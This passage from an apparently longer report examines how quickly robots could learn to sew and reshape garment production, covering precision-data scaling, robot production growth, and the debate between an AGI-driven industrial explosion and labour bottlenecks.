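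Sewing also needs precision, and precision can make data much less effective. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated arm to push a square peg into holes with different amounts of clearance. The failure rate *F* depended on the number of demonstrations *N* roughly as

*F* = *C* · *N*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants for each clearance. With 10 mm of clearance, *k* was 0.72, so halving the failure rate took 2^(1/0.72), or about 2.6, times as many demonstrations. With 4 mm, *k* was only 0.19, and halving the failure rate took about 38 times as many.

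These values make a big difference to how far GEN-1.5 is from factory reliability. To go from 83% success to 99%, it would have to cut its failure rate by a factor of 17. That would take about four hours of data instead of five minutes if the value for loose pegs applied, and about 250,000 hours if the value for tight pegs did. Neither value is likely to be right for GEN-1.5, which had a great deal of earlier training, but a tight tolerance could raise the data needed from an afternoon's worth to an amount impossible to collect.

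Xu and colleagues also estimated that more demonstrations would not improve precision on the peg task beyond about 2.4 mm. They attribute this limit to the whole system and found that adding a wrist camera lowered it. Aini aligns cloth to within 0.5 mm, so better equipment can get past such a limit. The experiment used rigid objects and one learning method, but it may help explain why robots learned to fold before they could sew. Holson, whom Brooks quotes, guesses that robots trained from demonstrations are accurate to 1 to 3 cm, which is enough to fold a towel.

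### Is sewing a fair sample?

Sewing is harder than most manual jobs in some ways and easier in others.

| Feature | Sewing | Many other manual jobs | Forecasts based on sewing would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Limp, and different in each fabric | Objects that keep their shape | Too late |
| Tolerance | About a millimetre | Often a centimetre or more | Too late |
| Speed | Must compete with a fast, practised worker | A home robot can take its time | Too late |
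| Wages | Low | Often higher | Too late |
| Repetition | The same part thousands of times | Each repair or meal is different | Too early |
| Surroundings | A fixed station with good light | Homes and building sites, which keep changing | Too early |

Robots' performance at other jobs suggests which differences matter more. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a survey of what robots can do, reports that warehouse robots pick thousands of types of object with over 99% reliability. Amazon's Vulcan handles soft and fragile items at close to human speed. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at a worker's speed.

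According to Xinhua, a robot from PIABOT Robotics tapped holes in metal seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, while a worker took about 18. At its fastest, the robot worked at about 140% of the worker's speed, at least twice the 50 to 70% that Aini reached with cuffs at Peacebird.

Robots do much worse when a job has many steps and varies each time. Epoch AI found that no robot could assemble an unfamiliar piece of IKEA furniture, and that no one had tried using a robot to cook a complete pasta dish. Both jobs mostly allow larger errors than sewing a seam does, and both can be done slowly, so variety seems to be the main obstacle.

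Robots picked warehouse items before they loaded sewing machines, and they loaded sewing machines before they could assemble furniture, so sewing falls somewhere in the middle. The 45-year delay is too long an estimate for work with rigid parts at a fixed station, and perhaps too short for home repairs or building work. The record is more useful for predicting the order in which robots will learn jobs than for predicting when they will learn them.

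### Aitu and the general-purpose robot makers

Jack, Aitu's parent company, tried unsuccessfully to work with makers of general-purpose robots, which seems to count against transfer. Jack's founder, Ruan, explained to Yi that a robot company may have good models, control software and hardware but still not understand how a garment is sewn or how the different machines have to work together. These are partly gaps in knowledge of the trade, not in dexterity. Ruan gave no test results, so it is unclear how far the robots fell short.

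The best evidence on the other side comes from the Toyota Research Institute. It ran 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones to compare a general model, refined for each task, with models trained only for a single task. Epoch AI reports that the general model did as well or better on nearly all the tasks.

These findings are compatible, because a general-purpose robot may be no use in a sewing room when it arrives and still be a better starting point than an untrained one. Physical Intelligence's results fit this too, since general training made success possible but the robot still failed about half the time. Aitu's experience does count against the idea that a factory will soon be able to buy a general robot and use it at a sewing station without specialised training.

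Jack may soon provide a better test of whether a robot's skills transfer between soft materials. It plans to use its robots to make bags, car seats and bras, according to Yi. Aitu needed about 100,000 hours of data to reach its present results in clothing. If a robot trained on shirts could learn to make car seats with a few hundred hours more, its skills would clearly transfer, but not if each product needed tens of thousands of hours.

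### Measurements that would tell the two views apart

Published success rates can't settle the disagreement because laboratories define "grasp" and "success" differently, as Six Degrees of Robotics' *Robot Dexterity Has a Benchmarking Problem* points out. Most demonstrations also leave out unfamiliar objects and places. The measurements below would be more informative if researchers repeated them the same way for each new generation of robots.

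| Measurement | If the wait will be long | If it will be short |
|---|---|---|
| New data needed for 99% success with an unfamiliar object or fabric | Stays at many hours | Falls towards minutes |
| Failure rate at a 1 mm tolerance as training data grows | Levels off | Keeps falling |
| Results with and without touch sensors when the camera's view is blocked | Touch makes a large difference | Cameras do almost as well |
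| Success on whole tasks that take an hour | Stays low even as single steps improve | Rises towards the level of short tasks |
| Relative speed at 99% success on new tasks | Stays far below a worker's | Approaches a worker's |

A poor result with cameras alone would support Brooks's argument about touch, but it would not establish his ten-year estimate, because companies could add better sensors sooner than he expects. The amount of new data a robot needs to learn a new job is a more direct test, since both sides agree that a general robot must learn new jobs quickly.

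Clothing factories could measure this now. Aitu could give Aini a fabric it has never handled, record how many hours of data and technicians' time it needs to regain its usual success rate and speed, and repeat the test with each new software version. A steep fall in those hours would be stronger evidence of general dexterity than another record on a cuff it already handles.

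## How fast capable robots could change physical production

Even if engineers built a robot tomorrow that could do every sewing job, clothing factories would keep most of their workers for years, because manufacturers would first have to make and sell millions of robots. How many years depends mainly on how fast robot production grows and how much of the work still needs people.

### Counting the machines for sewing

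On 25 November 2026, Aitu opened a factory for its sewing robots in Taizhou. Zhu, He and Xu report that the factory will be able to make 10,000 machines a year once Aitu adds a second production line in 2027. Lou, the Aitu manager, told Wang that the clothing industry employs about 150 million people worldwide.

If each robot replaces two workers, the low end of Aitu's estimate, robots could do half of the industry's work once there were 37.5 million of them. At a constant 10,000 a year, building that many would take 3,750 years. If yearly output instead grows by a factor *g* each year, the number built after *n* years is

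10,000 · (*g*ⁿ − 1) / (*g* − 1)

| Yearly output | Workers replaced per robot | Years until robots do half the work |
|---|---|---|
| Triples each year | 2 | 8 |
| Doubles each year | 3 | 11 |
| Doubles each year | 2 | 12 |
| Doubles each year | 1 | 13 |
| Grows by 50% a year | 2 | 19 |
| Grows by 11% a year | 2 | 58 |

The growth rate matters far more than the other numbers. Lou gives no source for the round figure of 150 million, but if the true number were half that, the twelve years would shrink only to eleven.

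Most of the change would come between the ninth and twelfth years. With output doubling each year, robots would do less than 1% of the work after six years, about 7% after nine, and 55% after twelve. If garment workers stayed in the trade for an average of 30 years, 5 million would leave it every year. Robots would not replace that many in a single year until the ninth year, so until then factories could reduce their workforce just by hiring fewer people.

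The calculation leaves out worn-out robots, but they make little difference while output is doubling, because most robots are new. If each robot lasted five years, 97% of all robots ever built would still be running. But once growth stopped, keeping 37.5 million robots in service would take 7.5 million replacements a year.

Changeover and idle time matter more. A robot that works two shifts at 60% of a person's speed, and loses a fifth of that time to changeovers, replaces about one worker instead of two. That adds only a year to the calculation, but it also doubles the cost of replacing each worker, so fewer factories would buy the robot and output might never double.

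The calculation also assumes that robots can do half of the work, though they have so far learned only a few operations. It further assumes that Aitu can sell everything it makes. By August 2026, Aitu had a "strategic" order for 2,000 robots from a robotics innovation centre, an order for 200 from a clothing company, and expressions of interest in just over 2,000 more. Together, these come to less than half of one year's planned capacity.

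### How fast factories have adopted machines

Automatic cutting systems took almost 20 years to become common, even though they saved cloth as well as labour.

Industrial robots have spread more slowly than their reputation suggests. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and the number in use rose 9% to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). These figures imply that about 30% of the new robots replaced old ones. More than half a century after industrial robots were introduced, factories worldwide have 152 for every 10,000 employees, or one for every 66, the federation reported in November 2026. South Korea, which has the highest ratio, has one for every nine.

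Production of new kinds of robot can grow much faster than production of established ones. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that production doubles every eight years for robot arms, every ten months for four-legged robots, and every six months for humanoids. They do not trust the humanoid trend, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

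Humanoid robot shipments in 2026 support that caution. Manufacturers shipped over 22,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Over 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, and another 19% to jobs such as guiding visitors. Only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, together about 4,000 robots.

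Humanoid robot shipments passed 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, but most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and public places, according to DIGITIMES's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Exceed 16,000 in 3Q26* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* had forecast that logistics, manufacturing and car making would take 72% of the humanoids installed in 2027. Total shipments are growing about as fast as Counterpoint expected, but those industries would have to become the main customers very quickly for the rest of its forecast to come true.

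TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, over 70% of them for "industrial and commercial" use. That category is broad enough to include a robot that greets customers in a shop, so factories' share may not be much larger than in the previous count.

The Chinese government wants the country to be able to deploy humanoids and similar robots on a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026, Xinhua reports. Chinese companies can already build that many. AgiBot, a Shanghai company, had alone built 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). However, China could meet the target without having 10,000 robots at work, so the number that factories keep using after trials would be a better measure.

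### How fast robot makers could expand

Denain and Rivière also ask how many robots manufacturers could build if demand suddenly became almost unlimited. When cost is not a constraint, a new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, employing 40,000 to 120,000 people. That workforce is small for so many robots, but it excludes the people who make the parts.

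The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If humanoid makers bought the entire current world supply, they could build about 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times as many as they built in 2025. Aini has no legs, so it probably needs fewer reducers than most humanoids.

Denain and Rivière compare robots with goods that governments rushed to produce more of. The Second World War raised the growth of American tank production from 2.6-fold to 4.5-fold a year. Synthetic rubber started from almost nothing and took four years to become a large industry, even with generous government funding. If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

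In *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), the market research firm IDC expects far fewer humanoids, just over 510,000 in 2030. The estimates are compatible because Denain and Rivière assume a surge in demand that IDC does not.

In the sewing calculation, the twelfth year of doubling requires 20 million robots, or 34 times the number of industrial robots that factories installed in 2025. That is a lot for one trade, but the wartime cases suggest that manufacturers could build that many if demand were strong enough. The more serious doubts are whether robots will be able to do the work and whether factories that pay low wages will buy them.

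### The argument for an industrial explosion

Some researchers expect much faster change once AI can do the engineering and robots can build more robots. The research organisation Forethought made this case in a 2025 essay, *The Industrial Explosion*. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) tries to estimate how fast the change would be. Binder works at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

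He starts by assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. He argues that such an AI could also operate machinery, because doing every remote job already requires real-time control and a good grasp of how objects move. The hardware exists too. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple split hooks that have no sense of touch.

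The next step is about growth. Today, building twice as many factories would be pointless, because there would be nobody to work in them. If factories could also make their own workers, an economy could put most of its output into expanding. Suppose industry uses up a share *a* of its yearly output on materials and worn-out machines, and needs equipment worth *b* years of output. If it reinvests everything else, it can grow each year by at most

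(1 − *a*) / *b*

With *a* and *b* both at one half, output would double every year. Binder does this calculation in more detail, using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment they own. He finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years after accounting for construction delays. If people consumed half of the output, doubling would take 20 months. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the result, because they are a small part of total output.

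The tables describe American production in 2017, so the estimate doesn't depend on new inventions, but it assumes full automation, and the build-up to that would be slower. Binder expects total economic output to take several years to double after AGI arrives, and electricity generation to take about four years. Factories might employ more people during the boom, because investors would compete for machinery and builders.

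Clothing could be among the last industries to change in this scenario. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour, and pays for itself in six weeks. A garment worker in Bangladesh on the new minimum wage earns roughly 66 cents an hour, assuming a 208-hour month. While robots were scarce, almost any factory in a rich country would outbid a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer for them.

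### The argument from bottlenecks

The main objection is that the work robots cannot do will limit output. Suppose 100 people make 100 garments an hour, with 80 people on task A and 20 on task B, and robots then take over all of task A. The 20 people on task B can still make 100 garments an hour, so output per worker has risen fivefold. If the other 80 learn task B, the factory can make 500 garments an hour. Faster robots won't raise output per worker any further, because each garment still needs 12 minutes of human work on task B.

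In general, automating a share *a* of the working time multiplies output per worker by at most

1 / (1 − *a*)

| Share of work automated | Largest gain in output per worker |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The same arithmetic limited how much a faster needle could raise a sewing room's output. It also applies to the Shengtai shirt line, where output per worker rose about 3.3 times by Aitu's figures. Making the robots there ten times faster would not reduce the remaining human work per shirt unless the robots also took over some of it.

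If robots raised output per worker fivefold, they would mainly reduce the number of people employed. Labour made up about a twelfth of a garment's retail price around 1980. If that is still true, eliminating 80% of the labour cost would cut the price by less than 7%, even if the robots were free, so shoppers would buy only a little more.

Binder accepts the arithmetic but thinks it matters less than people suppose. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because workers freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. He expects that by then somebody will probably have worked out how to automate that task too.

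Both sides therefore use the same formula but disagree about how much work will remain manual and for how long. The history of sewing supports the bottleneck side on both points. If all operations took equally long, automating every operation in Peacebird's easiest class would raise output per worker by a factor of only about 3.3. Three-dimensional seams are still mostly manual after four decades of attempts to automate them.

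But the engineers who failed to automate those seams did not have AGI to help them, and Binder's argument is about what happens once engineers have it, so the record is better evidence about the years before AGI than the years after. His reply also works better for a whole economy over a decade than for one factory, since a seamstress in Dhaka cannot quickly take over an unautomated job at a robot plant in Texas.

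### What faster progress in mathematics and software changes

AI has advanced much faster in mathematics and programming than in handling cloth. Binder notes that AI systems have begun to prove long-standing open problems and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. This progress speeds up some steps between a working robot and a changed industry much more than others.

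| Step | What better AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Designing robots and grippers | Calculations, drawings, comparing designs | Building prototypes and running them until they wear out |
| Training robots | Writing the software, finding methods that need fewer examples | Recording real work and testing on real cloth |
| Making robots | Planning factories, programming machine tools | Construction, installing equipment, expanding the supply of reducers |
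| Changing to a new style | Programming seam paths, designing template frames | Cutting the frames, sewing trial pieces, adjusting for the fabric |
| Selling to factories | Little | Trials over full shifts, finding the money |

New mathematics could make cloth simulations faster, but a robot would still have to measure each panel.

Collecting training data is one physical step that can be slow. A training centre that opened in Cixi, near Ningbo, in May 2026 has 40 robots practising work from nine industries, including textiles. Xinhua reports that the centre should provide just over 90 hours of effective training a day once it is fully running, or a little over two hours per robot. At that rate, collecting the 100,000 hours that Aitu says it used would take about three years, even if all the robots practised sewing.

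Recording people is much quicker. A thousand sewing workers wearing cameras for eight hours a day would produce 100,000 hours in less than three weeks, although a robot may learn less from an hour of a person's work than from an hour of its own. Better learning methods could also reduce the hours needed, and progress in software would help most here. If a robot could learn a new fabric from ten minutes of recordings instead of ten hours, changeovers would be shorter and small orders would become worth automating, even if the robot worked no faster.
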